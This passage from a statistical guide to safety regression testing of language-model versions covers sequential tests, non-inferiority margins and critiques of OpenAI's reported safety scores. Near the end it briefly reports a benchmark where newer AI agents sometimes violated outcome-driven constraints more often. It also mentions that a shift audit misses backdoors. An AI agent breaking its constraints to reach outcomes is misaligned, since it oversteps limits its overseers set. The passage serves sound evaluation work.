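| One pooled test | 6,180 | 690 | 60 |

(The Bonferroni row counts the regression as detected if the test flags at least one of the affected categories.)

The joint test is the best of the three only in the middle column, and only by a little. As Cohen pointed out, an improvement in one category can trigger it as easily as a regression can. For a release decision, it seems better to run a pooled test alongside Bonferroni-corrected tests, with α split between them. The corrected tests also identify which category regressed.

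These figures rely on the normal approximation, which is poor when a category has few flips. At a significance level of 0.5%, the exact McNemar test can't detect a regression in a category with fewer than eight flips, even if every flip is from safe to unsafe. With a flip rate of 4%, a category needs 200 items to produce eight flips on average. A 400-prompt test such as HarmBench, divided into ten equal categories, would average fewer than two flips per category, so it could detect only very large regressions within a category.

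An evaluator who can write new items for a retest can use fewer items overall than Bonferroni requires. The evaluator tests every category at the ordinary 5% level, retests any flagged category on new items, and declares a regression only if the retest flags it too. An unchanged category fails both tests 0.25% of the time, so the false-alarm rate over ten categories is about 2.5%. For 80% power overall, each stage needs about 840 items per category. If nothing has changed, the first stage flags 0.5 categories on average, and the total is about 8,800 items, compared with 11,700 under Bonferroni. The retest must use new items because a chance result that caused the first flag would partly carry over if the old ones were reused.

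### Combining the categories' results

Kübler and colleagues had a similar problem with their compressed models, which they tested on up to six benchmarks. They propose three ways to get a single p-value. The pooled test adds up the flips from all the benchmarks and applies the exact one-sided McNemar test to the totals. The largest-drop test calculates z for each benchmark, takes the highest, and compares it with the highest z in simulations where every flip is a coin toss. Fisher's method, which dates from the 1930s, combines the benchmarks' separate p-values:

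X² = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

With T independent benchmarks and no real change, this has a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom.

If ten equal categories each have a p-value of 0.15, none is close to significant alone, but Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.009 and pooling gives about 0.0005. If instead one category has a p-value of 0.001 and the other nine have 0.5, Fisher's method and pooling both give about 0.16, which isn't significant. A Bonferroni correction would flag that one category, because its p-value is below the corrected threshold of 0.005.

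The researchers' simulations show the same pattern. They generated 1 to 20 benchmarks of 500 to 10,000 items each, with 10% of items flipping. When 52% of flips were for the worse on every benchmark, the pooled test had the most power. When 58% were for the worse on a single benchmark and the others were unchanged, the largest-drop test did best, and adding unaffected benchmarks made the regression harder to detect. Fisher's method ranked between the other two in both cases. All three tests had false alarm rates of about 5% or less.

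The choice of test mattered for one of their real models. Storing the weights of the smaller Llama chat model in 8 bits reduced its overall accuracy by only 0.11 points, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 17 of the 21 flips were from right to wrong. The largest-drop test gave a p-value of 0.014 and Fisher's method gave 0.013. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three tests rejects, which could in principle raise the false-alarm rate to 15%, and they tested 13 altered models. So the GPQA result is weak evidence of a real loss, though it is a good reason to try more science questions.

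The pooled test gives the same result however the evaluator divides the items into categories, but the results of the other two tests depend on that division. The evaluator should therefore fix the categories before seeing any results. Someone who can redraw them afterwards will usually find a category that appears to have regressed.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, offer the Simes correction as an alternative to Bonferroni. For ten categories, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/10, the next with 2α/10 and so on. If α is 0.05 and the two smallest p-values are 0.008 and 0.009, Bonferroni does not reject because both are above 0.005, but Simes does because 0.009 is below 0.010. The Simes correction requires independent or positively related tests, and a rejection shows only that at least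 one category has changed.

### Looking at the results early

Evaluations can take days, so an evaluator will want to check the results as they arrive. A fixed-n test allows for only one look. Its z fluctuates as items come in, so an evaluator who stops the first time it crosses the critical value may flag a regression because of an unlucky stretch that later items would have offset. With five equally spaced looks, a two-sided test at a nominal 5% gives false alarms about 14% of the time, and a one-sided test about 13%. An evaluator who keeps adding items and checking without limit will eventually flag every unchanged model.

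Clinical researchers solved this problem by planning the looks in advance and raising the critical value. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI benchmarks. It uses the statistician Stuart Pocock's version, which has the same critical value at every look, about 2.12 for five looks and a one-sided α of 5%. To keep 80% power in the running example, the evaluator has to be ready to run about 780 shared items instead of 620, but can often stop well before that if the regression is real.

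On a leaderboard of 206 models that work with images and text, Arviv and colleagues cut the amount of evaluation by 80% by stopping once the 95% interval for a model's score was within 2.5 points either way. That is too imprecise to detect a 2-point regression, so early stopping is unlikely to save as much in a safety test. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of efficient evaluation methods, also notes that savings from early stopping depend on how difficult the comparison is.

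Early stopping also requires running the items in random order. If the violence prompts come first, a test that stops early has measured only violence. Variants of one template should be run together and count as a single observation.

### The sequential probability ratio test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which lets evaluators check the results after every item. It compares two specific hypotheses by keeping a running ratio of how likely the data are under each. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the SPRT to estimate how much text is needed to tell a leading language model from a cheaper one.

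In the running example, flips go to unsafe 75% of the time if the regression is real and 50% of the time if nothing has changed. The ratio starts at 1. A flip to unsafe multiplies it by 0.75/0.50, or 1.5, and a flip to safe multiplies it by 0.25/0.50, or 0.5. Items that don't flip leave it alone. The evaluator stops and declares a regression if the ratio reaches

(1 − β)/α = 0.80/0.05 = 16

and stops and declares no regression of this size if it falls to

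β/(1 − α) = 0.20/0.95 = 0.21

Any set of results that raises the ratio to 16 or more is at least 16 times as likely under the regression as under no change. Such results should occur in 80% of tests when the regression is real, so they can occur in no more than about 5% of tests (80%/16) when it isn't. Seven flips to unsafe in a row are enough to trigger an alarm, and three flips to safe in a row are enough for a pass.

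Wald also showed that the average number of flips the test needs is the average logarithm of the ratio at the end divided by the average change in the logarithm per flip. If the regression is real, this gives about 15 flips, or 360 items, compared with 25 flips and 620 items for the fixed test. If nothing has changed and 4% of items still flip, it gives about 9 flips, or 230 items. The true averages are slightly higher, since the last flip usually takes the ratio past its limit. An unlucky run can also last longer than the fixed test, so the evaluator needs spare items or a rule for what to do when they run out.

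Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the SPRT to show that a dangerous capability is absent, meaning that a single model's success rate is below a set threshold. They report that the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability really is absent.

Suppose the threshold is 1% and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of clearing a model whose true rate is 0.2%. A fixed test needs 628 trials with at most two successes. In an SPRT of 0.2% against 1%, each failed attempt is slight evidence for the lower rate, and 345 in a row are enough to clear the model. One success adds about 200 trials. The SPRT saves trials because it adds these only when a success occurs, while the fixed test always includes enough to allow for two successes. As with any bound on a single model's rate, a pass doesn't rule out a regression from the previous version.

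### Testing by betting

The SPRT needs a specific alternative. If 60% of flips are toward unsafe, rather than the assumed 75%, the likelihood ratio tends to fall, and the test will usually report no regression. Testing by betting avoids committing to one alternative. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) describes the procedure, which works as follows in the running example.

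The evaluator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, before each item, stakes a share s of it on the item flipping to unsafe. The wealth W then changes to

new W = W × (1 + s × D)

where D is 1 for a flip to unsafe, −1 for a flip to safe and 0 otherwise. If the versions are equally safe, the bet is fair and no way of choosing s can make the wealth grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α to α. The evaluator declares a regression when the wealth reaches 20 and can look as often as desired, stop for any reason, or carry on with more items.

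With s fixed at 0.5, the wealth equals the SPRT's ratio, because the factors are again 1.5 and 0.5. But it has to reach 20 instead of 16, and no lower limit ends the test early. By Wald's formula, this takes about 23 flips, or 570 items, on average. That is only slightly fewer items than the fixed test needs, but the evaluator can keep testing until the regression shows up. A 60:40 split calls for a stake of only 0.2, so practical versions adjust the stake as results arrive. This is allowed as long as each stake depends only on earlier items.

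Each harm category can have its own wealth, and Bharti and colleagues compare ways of combining them. With ten categories, the Bonferroni version raises an alarm when any one category's wealth reaches 200. The evaluator can instead average the ten wealths or, if the categories are independent, multiply them, and raise an alarm when the result reaches 20. In simulations with 250 streams of data, the product was fastest when 75% of the streams had gone wrong. When only a few had, it failed to raise an alarm within 1,000 steps because the unaffected streams lowered the product. A "balanced" test, which averages the product and the average, was close to the best method in both cases. It seems a sensible default for an evaluator who doesn't know whether a regression will be narrow or broad.

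*Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) combined evidence from ten groups of sentence-completion questions to test whether a larger model beat a smaller one in at least one group. The test needed 55% fewer questions than the full set for one pair of models and 80% fewer for another. The models in each pair were old and differed greatly in size, so two versions of one model would probably take more questions to tell apart.

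Betting can also reduce the number of human labels. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, choose prompts one at a time for people to label, using a language model's judgments as a guide, until they can classify an update as better, worse or within a tolerance. Rarely labelling the prompts on which the automatic judge is confident means every stake has to stay small, because if one of those prompts is sampled and turns out badly, its rarity gives it a very large weight. In simulations with 3,000 prompts and a tolerance of 5 points, a standard method that rarely labels such prompts needed 6.5 times as many labels on average as their method. Choosing prompts at random, with the judge's corrections, needed only 1.16 times as many.

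The bets remain valid when the evaluator chooses the next item based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this property to let an auditor search for a system's weak points. In a comparison of two versions, such a search changes what the test measures, because the items no longer represent the original pool.

### An audit for shifts in behaviour

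Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used betting to test for changes in toxicity. They sent each prompt to the original and the changed model, and Google's Perspective API scored both responses from 0 to 1. A small neural network, trained only on earlier prompts, converted the two scores into a bet:

new W = W × (1 + φ(original's score) − φ(changed model's score)) / exp(ε)

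Here φ is the network's output and ε is a tolerance. Dividing by exp(ε) stops the wealth from growing when the change is smaller than the tolerance. After each batch, the network is retrained on all the data so far.

The researchers started with chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B and trained each on unsafe responses, saving ten increasingly altered copies. With no tolerance and a false-alarm limit of 5%, the audit detected even the least altered Llama copies in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts to detect larger shifts, often a few hundred.

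They also trained Llama on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as translation and writing code. Average toxicity rose in all five models, and with a strict tolerance the audit flagged each of them in every run of up to 4,000 prompts. The most toxic model was trained to explain code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than the deliberately uncensored Llama used for comparison. A developer who tested only the skills in the training data would have missed the rise in toxicity.

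To show the danger of repeatedly checking the data, they compared the audit with an ordinary test repeated after every 25 prompts. In 72 runs with unchanged models, the audit gave one false alarm and the repeated test gave four. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, so the case for the audit depends on the mathematics.

The few hundred prompts used in these experiments don't indicate how many the running example needs. In the experiments, every prompt gave a graded score and retraining shifted many of those scores, whereas a rise from 2% to 4% shows up only in the few items that flip. The audit also tests for any change in the scores, including an improvement, so the evaluator needs to check the direction afterwards. Richter and colleagues add that the audit isn't designed to find narrow changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only after a particular trigger.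 It can track several behaviours at once, but setting a separate tolerance for each requires parallel tests with a correction such as Bonferroni.

### Small regressions that add up

Suppose that each of five releases raises the failure rate by 0.4 points, taking it from 2% to 4% in total. If the developer compares each release with the previous one on 620 fresh shared items, and 4% of the items flip each time, each test has only 13% power. The chance that at least one of the five tests raises an alarm is 49%, compared with 23% if all five releases were harmless. There is therefore a 51% chance that all five releases pass, even though together they double the failure rate.

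Comparing the fifth release directly with the original tests for the full 2-point difference, so power returns to 80%. This is the main argument for keeping a fixed old version as a reference. The comparison with the previous release is still useful because it catches sudden changes and helps to identify their cause. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) also uses a reference, for AI systems that analyse data and keep being updated. Each update runs beside a reference analysis on the same new datasets before it is deployed.

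Using a fixed reference has drawbacks. Versions that are further apart probably share fewer failures, so pairing helps less, and the power with 620 items could fall to as little as 66%. An unlucky run of the reference would also bias every later comparison, so the reference needs several reruns. The same grader should score the old and new responses.

Another approach puts an upper bound on total drift by measuring how often successive versions disagree. If each of four releases changes the pass/fail result on less than 0.5% of requests, the first and last versions differ on less than 2%, so the failure rate can't have risen by more than 2 percentage points. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, developed a test that requires labels only for inputs on which two versions disagree. According to *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), the test's guarantees combine across successive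 releases, but overall disagreement is rarely small because a useful update should change many decisions. Under that paper's alternative method, the developer declares in advance which kinds of input an update should affect and tests for changes on all others.

False alarms also accumulate over frequent releases. A developer who tests twelve harmless releases a year at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. A Bonferroni correction over the year would make every test less sensitive, which seems unwise because a missed regression reaches users, whereas a false alarm only requires a retest. Retesting on new items is the better remedy here too.

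The list of items will also change over time, as prompts leak into training data or new kinds of attack appear. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) starts a new test whenever a benchmark gains items, because evidence about the old list doesn't carry over to the new one. The reference version's stored results don't cover the new items, so the developer has to keep that version available to run on them.

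## Showing that a new version is no worse

Developers often release a new version after a test finds no significant rise in failures. If the test has too few items, that result is weak evidence of safety. Ruling out a serious worsening requires a different test, called a non-inferiority test.

### The GPT-5.5 scores

In April 2026, OpenAI reported how GPT-5.5 handled difficult prompts in nine categories of harm. Each score is the share of responses that didn't break the company's policies. GPT-5.5 scored 0.8 to 3.2 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking in three categories and lower in the six below. The last column gives the number of items that a one-sided test on separate samples would need to detect each fall with 80% power, assuming the true fall equals the observed one.

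| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | Fall in points | Items per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 | 7.5 | 80 |
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 | 7.5 | 185 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.959 | 2.8 | 410 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.966 | 0.941 | 2.5 | 870 |
| Sexual | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.8 | 12,700 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.7 | 880 |

The normal formula gives slightly too few items for the two categories in which GPT-5.4 had no failures. An exact test would need about 90 items for extremism and 960 for nonviolent illicit behaviour.

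OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 performed on par with GPT-5.4 and that the regressions were not statistically significant "for most categories". It didn't name the exceptions, though it attributed the "hate" score to translation requests. The table has no item counts, intervals or named test, so readers can't tell how large a regression the comparison could have detected. If each version had been tested on 100 "sexual/minors" prompts, for example, a test would have missed a true fall of 2.5 points about 79% of the time.

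The rounded extremism scores can be used to estimate how many prompts the test had. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave scores of 0.962 and 0.981 for newer models in the same category. If each score is a simple share of prompts passed, the smallest test that could produce these two scores and GPT-5.5's 0.925 has 53 prompts, and the next smallest has 106. With 53 prompts, GPT-5.4 failed none and GPT-5.5 failed four, which gives a one-sided p-value of 6.3% in the exact test. With 106 prompts, the counts are zero and eight, and the p-value is 0.4%. The difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could therefore be significant or not, depending on the number of prompts, which OpenAI did not report.

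The self-harm result is harder to dismiss. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described that model's improvement over GPT-5.2 on self-harm as statistically significant. In the April table, the score rises from 0.961 for GPT-5.2 to 0.987 for GPT-5.4, then falls to 0.959 for GPT-5.5. If OpenAI used the same prompts and statistical test both times, the fall should be about as significant as the rise.

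### How much a non-significant result shows

If nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a non-significant result 95% of the time. If there is a regression, it does so with probability 1 − power. A non-significant result therefore multiplies the odds that nothing has changed by

0.95 / (1 − power)

The factor is 1.2 when power is 20% and 4.75 when power is 80%. In the running example, a test with 500 separate items per version has 58% power, which gives a factor of 2.3. An evaluator who initially thought that a doubling of the failure rate and no change were equally likely would still give the doubling a 31% probability after a non-significant result.

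*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two rules for releasing an update. Under the first, the update is released unless the data show that it is worse by more than a set limit. Under the second, it is released only if the data show that any decline is within the limit. Suppose an update is 20 points worse, the limit is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The update passes the first rule 56% of the time and the second less than 0.1% of the time. A noisier test makes the first rule easier to pass, so a developer who relies on that rule has no incentive to add items.

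In the simulations, a harmful update was released under the first rule in 92.7% of trials with one category and 99.7% with 32, compared with about 3% under the second rule. The first rule became more lenient with more categories because a Bonferroni correction raised the threshold for each category's alarm. These errors are less serious than the percentages suggest, because the "harmful" update was 2.2 points worse in one category and the limit was 2 points. A developer might not care much about the extra 0.2 points, but the first rule doesn't guarantee that larger regressions will be caught either.

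### The non-inferiority test

Before the test, the evaluator fixes a margin M, the largest worsening that they are prepared to accept. The null hypothesis is now that the new version is worse by at least the margin (Δ ≥ M), and the evaluator looks for evidence against it. When both versions answer the same n items, the test statistic is

T = √n × (M − D̄) / S

where D̄ and S are the mean and standard deviation of the score differences, as before. If T exceeds the usual one-sided critical value, the evaluator declares the new version non-inferior. For normally distributed differences, T follows a noncentral t distribution with

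δ = √n × (M − Δ) / σ

so power depends on the gap between the margin and the true difference. Solving for n as before gives

n = (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / (M − Δ)²

The table uses a 2-point margin and a flip rate of 4%.

| True change in failure rate | Gap to the margin | Shared items for 80% power | Chance of passing with 620 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point better | 3 points | 275 | 98% |
| No change | 2 points | 620 | 80% |
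| 0.5 points worse | 1.5 points | 1,100 | 59% |
| 1 point worse | 1 point | 2,470 | 34% |
| 1.5 points worse | 0.5 points | 9,890 | 15% |
| 2 points worse | 0 | None is enough | 5% |

In the running example, the non-inferiority test needs the same 620 items as the regression test if the new version is unchanged, because both tests have to distinguish no change from a 2-point rise. The regression test has a 20% chance of missing a 2-point rise and a 5% chance of flagging an unchanged version. The non-inferiority test reverses these rates, with a 5% chance of passing a version that is 2 points worse and a 20% chance of failing an unchanged one. It seems better for a safety decision because it puts the stricter limit on the more harmful mistake, which is passing a worse version.

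A version that is slightly worse may need far more items to pass. An evaluator who expects a new model to be a little less safe but more helpful should choose the number of items based on that expected loss of safety, rather than assuming a true difference of zero.

### Checking with a confidence interval

The same test can be done with a confidence interval. The evaluator calculates a one-sided 95% upper limit for the true difference,

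upper limit = D̄ + 1.645 × standard error

and declares non-inferiority if it is below the margin. Suppose 25 of 620 shared items flip, 15 to unsafe and 10 to safe. The observed rise is 0.8 points, the standard error is also 0.8 points, and the upper limit is 2.1 points. McNemar's test gives a z of only 1.0, so there is no significant regression, but the new version still fails a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. With 13 flips to unsafe and 12 to safe, the upper limit would be 1.5 points and the version would pass.

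The opposite can happen in a large test. If 400 of 10,000 items flip, 235 to unsafe and 165 to safe, z is 3.5 and the upper limit is about 1.0 point. The new version is both significantly worse and non-inferior, because the regression is small and precisely measured. Reporting the interval avoids the confusion of using both labels.

The formula is unreliable when very few items flip. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had both passed all 53 extremism prompts, the formula would give an upper limit of zero, but the exact upper limit on GPT-5.5's failure rate would still be 5.5%. A test of that size can't show that the new version is within a 2-point margin, even with a perfect score.

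One shortcut is to check whether the new version's score lies inside the old version's confidence interval. OpenAI does this for a test of gender stereotypes, describing GPT-5.5 as within the confidence intervals of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Like Luettgau and colleagues' rule for comparing intervals, this check is easier to pass with fewer items, so it can't replace a confidence interval for the difference between the two versions' scores.

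### A safety drop that Xu and colleagues could only bound

The refusal test by Xu and colleagues is a good example of reporting a bound. It showed a 10-point drop on 10 prompts, but the drop disappeared with 50 prompts. The larger test covered nine kinds of harm and used four answers to each prompt. The repeated answers gave a design effect between 1.8 and 2.8.

In three runs on a model trained on the majority answers among its own samples, only one change was significant, a fall of 11.5 points (95% interval 3.4 to 19.6). That run alone would have looked like solid evidence that the training had made the model less safe, but the three runs together supported only a bound of about eleven points.

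That figure matches the smallest change the test could reliably detect, which was 9 to 12 points. A rough upper confidence limit is about the same here, although it measures something different from a minimum detectable change. The three runs average a fall of 4.5 points. Since they used the same prompts, it is cautious to treat the average as no more precise than one run, with a standard error of about 4 points. The upper limit is then 4.5 + 1.645 × 4, or about 11 points.

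With a 2-point margin, this model would clearly fail a non-inferiority test. The test would need about 1,240 prompts, with four answers each, to give an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing. That is 25 times as many prompts as were used.

### Equivalence

A non-inferiority test sets no limit on how much better the new version can be. Sometimes an evaluator wants to show that a model hasn't changed much in either direction, for instance after a software change that shouldn't affect its answers. Another reason to check both directions is that a large drop in failures might mean the model refuses too much.

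The usual method is two one-sided tests. The first test's null hypothesis is that the new version is worse by at least M, and the second's is that it is better by at least M. If both null hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, the evaluator declares the versions equivalent. This is the same as checking that a two-sided 90% interval lies entirely between −M and M. The interval is 90% because each test uses 5%, and at most one of the null hypotheses can be true.

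Even if nothing has changed, either test can fail by chance, so each is allowed a miss rate of only 10%, half of the 20% total. This raises the required δ from 2.49 to 2.93 and the number of shared items from 620 to about 860. Two versions with equivalent overall failure rates may still fail on different requests.

### Choosing a margin

The margin is the largest worsening that is acceptable, and statistics can't determine it. Drug researchers often set it as a fraction of the established drug's benefit over a placebo, and a similar method works for safety training. If a model fails 10% of items without safety training and the old version fails 2%, the training lowered the failure rate by 8 percentage points. With a 2-point margin, the new version could lose up to a quarter of that benefit and still count as no worse.

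Another approach is to estimate the additional harm. If one user request in 1,000 resembles the test items, a 2-point rise means about 20 more unsafe responses per million requests. An evaluator can then decide whether that number is tolerable. It might be for mild insults, but it probably isn't for instructions that could kill people.

The increase that a fixed margin allows also depends on the old failure rate. A 2-point margin allows almost a doubling from 2%, and a 20-fold rise from 0.1%. For rare failures, limiting the ratio of the two rates makes more sense. In the running example, a limit of 1.5 times the old rate gives a margin of 1 point, which requires about 2,470 shared items even if the true failure rate has not changed.

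For sexual/minors prompts, a 1-point margin would take about 4,060 separate items per version if both models failed at GPT-5.4's rate of 3.4%. The difficulty of running a test that large doesn't justify accepting a larger risk. An evaluator who can't run enough items should report the upper limit on the increase in failure rate that the test did establish.

The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results. For a test of biochemistry knowledge, OpenAI decided in advance that a rise of 30 points over GPT-5.4 would need further investigation. GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 points higher. This is a test of dangerous capability, and 30 points is a wide margin, but readers can see what result would have led OpenAI to investigate further.

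A non-inferiority test also needs items and graders that can reveal a difference. The sensitivity and specificity of the grader in the earlier example shrink every true difference to 88% of its size, so a version that is 2.2 points worse appears only 1.9 points worse. To enforce a true margin of 2 points, the evaluator must set the observed margin at 1.76. Very easy items cause a similar problem, because both versions will pass them even if one has become much worse at handling difficult requests. Evaluators can check the test by running a model known to be less safe and confirming that it fails.

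### Several categories and several candidates

If an evaluation covers ten kinds of harm, the developer may require non-inferiority in all of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that this needs no Bonferroni correction. An unacceptable version is worse by more than the margin in at least one category. To be released, it would have to pass the test for that category, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so.

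Power falls when a new version must be shown to be no worse in every category. With 620 shared items in each of ten independent categories, an unchanged version has an 80% chance of passing each test but only an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising the overall chance to 80% requires about 1,340 items per category.

Very small categories can block every update. In a trial on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues required each digit's accuracy to fall by no more than 3 points, with only 35 to 37 test images per digit. Every update failed, including one that raised average accuracy. Their test used Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that scores lie within a known range. To pass, an update had to beat the old model by about 38 points on every digit. In the running example, the same method would need about 45,000 shared items instead of 620, because it doesn't use the fact that 96%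 of items don't flip.

Developers also often choose among many candidate models. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly beyond the limit, and released any that passed an ordinary 5% test. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing α by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. A more efficient solution is to pick one candidate using separate development items, then test it once on items not used to choose it.

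### The objection that margins permit slow decline

A common objection to non-inferiority testing is that small regressions can add up over several releases. Suppose each new version's failure rate is 1 percentage point higher than the last version's, and the developer compares the two using a 2-point margin and 2,470 shared items. Each version has an 80% chance of passing, so the chance that five in a row pass is 33%. If they do, the failure rate will have risen from 2% to 7%. Adding items makes five passes more likely, because a larger test is more likely to show that a 1-point increase is within the 2-point margin.

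Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software, with a 5-point margin on both sensitivity and specificity. Each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between updates. When the policy compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures ended up well below their starting values, even though the policy required every update to be better on at least one measure.

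Comparing every release with a fixed old version limits the total decline, but it can allow later updates to lose nearly everything that earlier ones gained. For this reason, a policy that compared updates only with the original version performed worst in another simulation by Feng and colleagues, in which the software first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policies that performed well in both simulations required each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version.

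Whether OpenAI's self-harm scores improved or worsened depends on which earlier version is the reference. In the July table, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.945, which is better than GPT-5.5's 0.917 but worse than GPT-5.4's 0.987. A developer who compared GPT-5.6 Sol only with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.5, would miss the decline from GPT-5.4.

A developer can keep several old versions for comparison, but each one adds a test that an acceptable update might fail by chance. Zhang and colleagues mention another option, limiting the total worsening across successive releases, but they didn't test it. The objection therefore seems to be a good argument against comparing only with the previous version, not against using margins. A developer who sets no margin still accepts some unknown amount of worsening.

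### How other reports describe uncertainty

OpenAI's reports have become somewhat more specific about uncertainty. In late 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* called a fall in the harassment score from 0.815 to 0.747 one of several "light regressions" and gave no interval. It did warn that its live-traffic measurements had wide error bars, and it applied the label of low statistical confidence to both improvements and regressions.

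For part of the results in the July 2026 report, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and compared how often their final responses broke its rules. It used a two-sided Fisher's exact test at the 10% level, without correcting for the number of categories. This is a reasonable choice for detecting regressions, because it is equivalent to a one-sided test at about the 5% level and a correction would reduce power.

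The test flagged a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. Detecting a change that small with 80% power takes about 185,000 responses per version. OpenAI judged the rise acceptable because the absolute rate remained low. That judgment may well be right, but without a margin set in advance, readers can't tell how large a rise would have been unacceptable.

OpenAI reported that on its difficult prompts, the GPT-5.6 models performed similarly to earlier ones except on gore. The gore scores are consistent with a test of 65 prompts, which would mean 13 failures for GPT-5.5, 19 for Sol, and 26 and 27 for the smaller Terra and Luna models. If the results are treated as separate samples, the increase over GPT-5.5 would not be significant for Sol (z = 1.2) but would be for Terra (z = 2.5) and Luna (z = 2.7).

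The July table also shows how much scores can move between reports. GPT-5.5's self-harm score was 4.2 points lower than in April, a larger drop than the original one from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI notes that it retests recent snapshots of older models, so the model may have changed slightly, and chance probably played a part. However, the scores for GPT-5.4 and earlier models are identical to April's, even for "hate", which OpenAI had since merged with "harassment". OpenAI therefore seems to have copied these scores from the earlier table, so comparisons within the July table may mix different tests as well as different models.

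OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gave 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and warned that observing no failures doesn't show that a model will respect restrictions elsewhere. Yet it dismissed a regression on hateful image prompts as not statistically significant.

An outside benchmark gives a better example of how to compare versions. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested nine pairs of old and new models on the same scenarios and published an interval for each paired difference. The newer model misbehaved less often in five pairs and more often in four. The paper bases its claim that newer models can regress on the results for the Grok and GPT pairs, and treats the changes in four other pairs as within sampling noise. Readers can use the intervals to check each pair against their own margin.

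## Planning an evaluation from start to finish

It is safer to start from the decision that the test should inform and calculate the number of items (n) late in the process, because an evaluator who starts from the items already on hand will tend to find reasons why they are enough. A workable order is to name the decision, fix the smallest regression that matters, choose α and power, estimate the flip rate and the grouping, compute n, check it by simulation, and write the plan down before running anything.

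### The decision and the smallest regression

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a new version or hold it back for investigation. The old version fails 2% of items, and the developer decides that a rise to 4% would justify a delay, so Δ is 2 percentage points. Like a non-inferiority margin, Δ is a judgment about harm, so the developer can't get it from a pilot.

The developer also has to accept that the test will often miss smaller regressions. With the number of items calculated below, it would flag a 1-point rise only about half the time.

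### Setting α and power by cost

The usual α of 5% and power of 80% make a miss four times as likely as a false alarm. Cohen justified the 80% convention, which he proposed, by treating a false alarm as roughly four times as serious as a miss. That may suit a scientist who worries about publishing something untrue. In safety testing, a false alarm usually causes a delay, while a miss exposes users to a less safe model, so the convention often puts the stricter limit on the less serious error.

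A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the probability that the new version has the regression, C_miss the cost of missing it and C_false the cost of a false alarm. Then

expected cost = q × β × C_miss + (1 − q) × α × C_false + cost of the items

Suppose q is 0.2, a missed regression costs $500,000 and a false alarm costs $50,000. The items come in templates of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within templates, and each template costs $50 to write, run and grade. All these figures are invented for illustration.

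| α | Power | Templates | Expected cost of errors | Cost of items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 118 | $22,000 | $5,900 | $27,900 |
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 118 | $13,000 | $5,900 | $18,900 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 163 | $9,000 | $8,150 | $17,150 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 206 | $7,000 | $10,300 | $17,300 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 300 | $3,000 | $15,000 | $18,000 |

The first two rows use the same items. Lowering the critical value from 1.645 to 0.842 swaps the two error rates and cuts the total by about a third.

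For a fixed number of items, we can also solve for the cheapest critical value. Lowering it slightly prevents misses in proportion to the height of the right-hand curve at that point, and adds false alarms in proportion to the height of the left-hand curve. The expected cost is lowest where the two effects balance, which for normal curves gives

z = δ/2 + ln(K)/δ, where K = (1 − q) × C_false / (q × C_miss)

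Here K is 0.4 and δ is 2.49, so the best critical value is 0.87, close to the one in the second row. If q is 0.2, the conventional 1.645 would be best only if a missed regression were about 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

The costs are hard to estimate, and q is probably even harder. The last three totals in the table are within $900 of each other, so a moderate error in the inputs would matter little. A much larger error could matter. For example, if a missed regression cost $5 million, 99% power would be well worth the additional templates.

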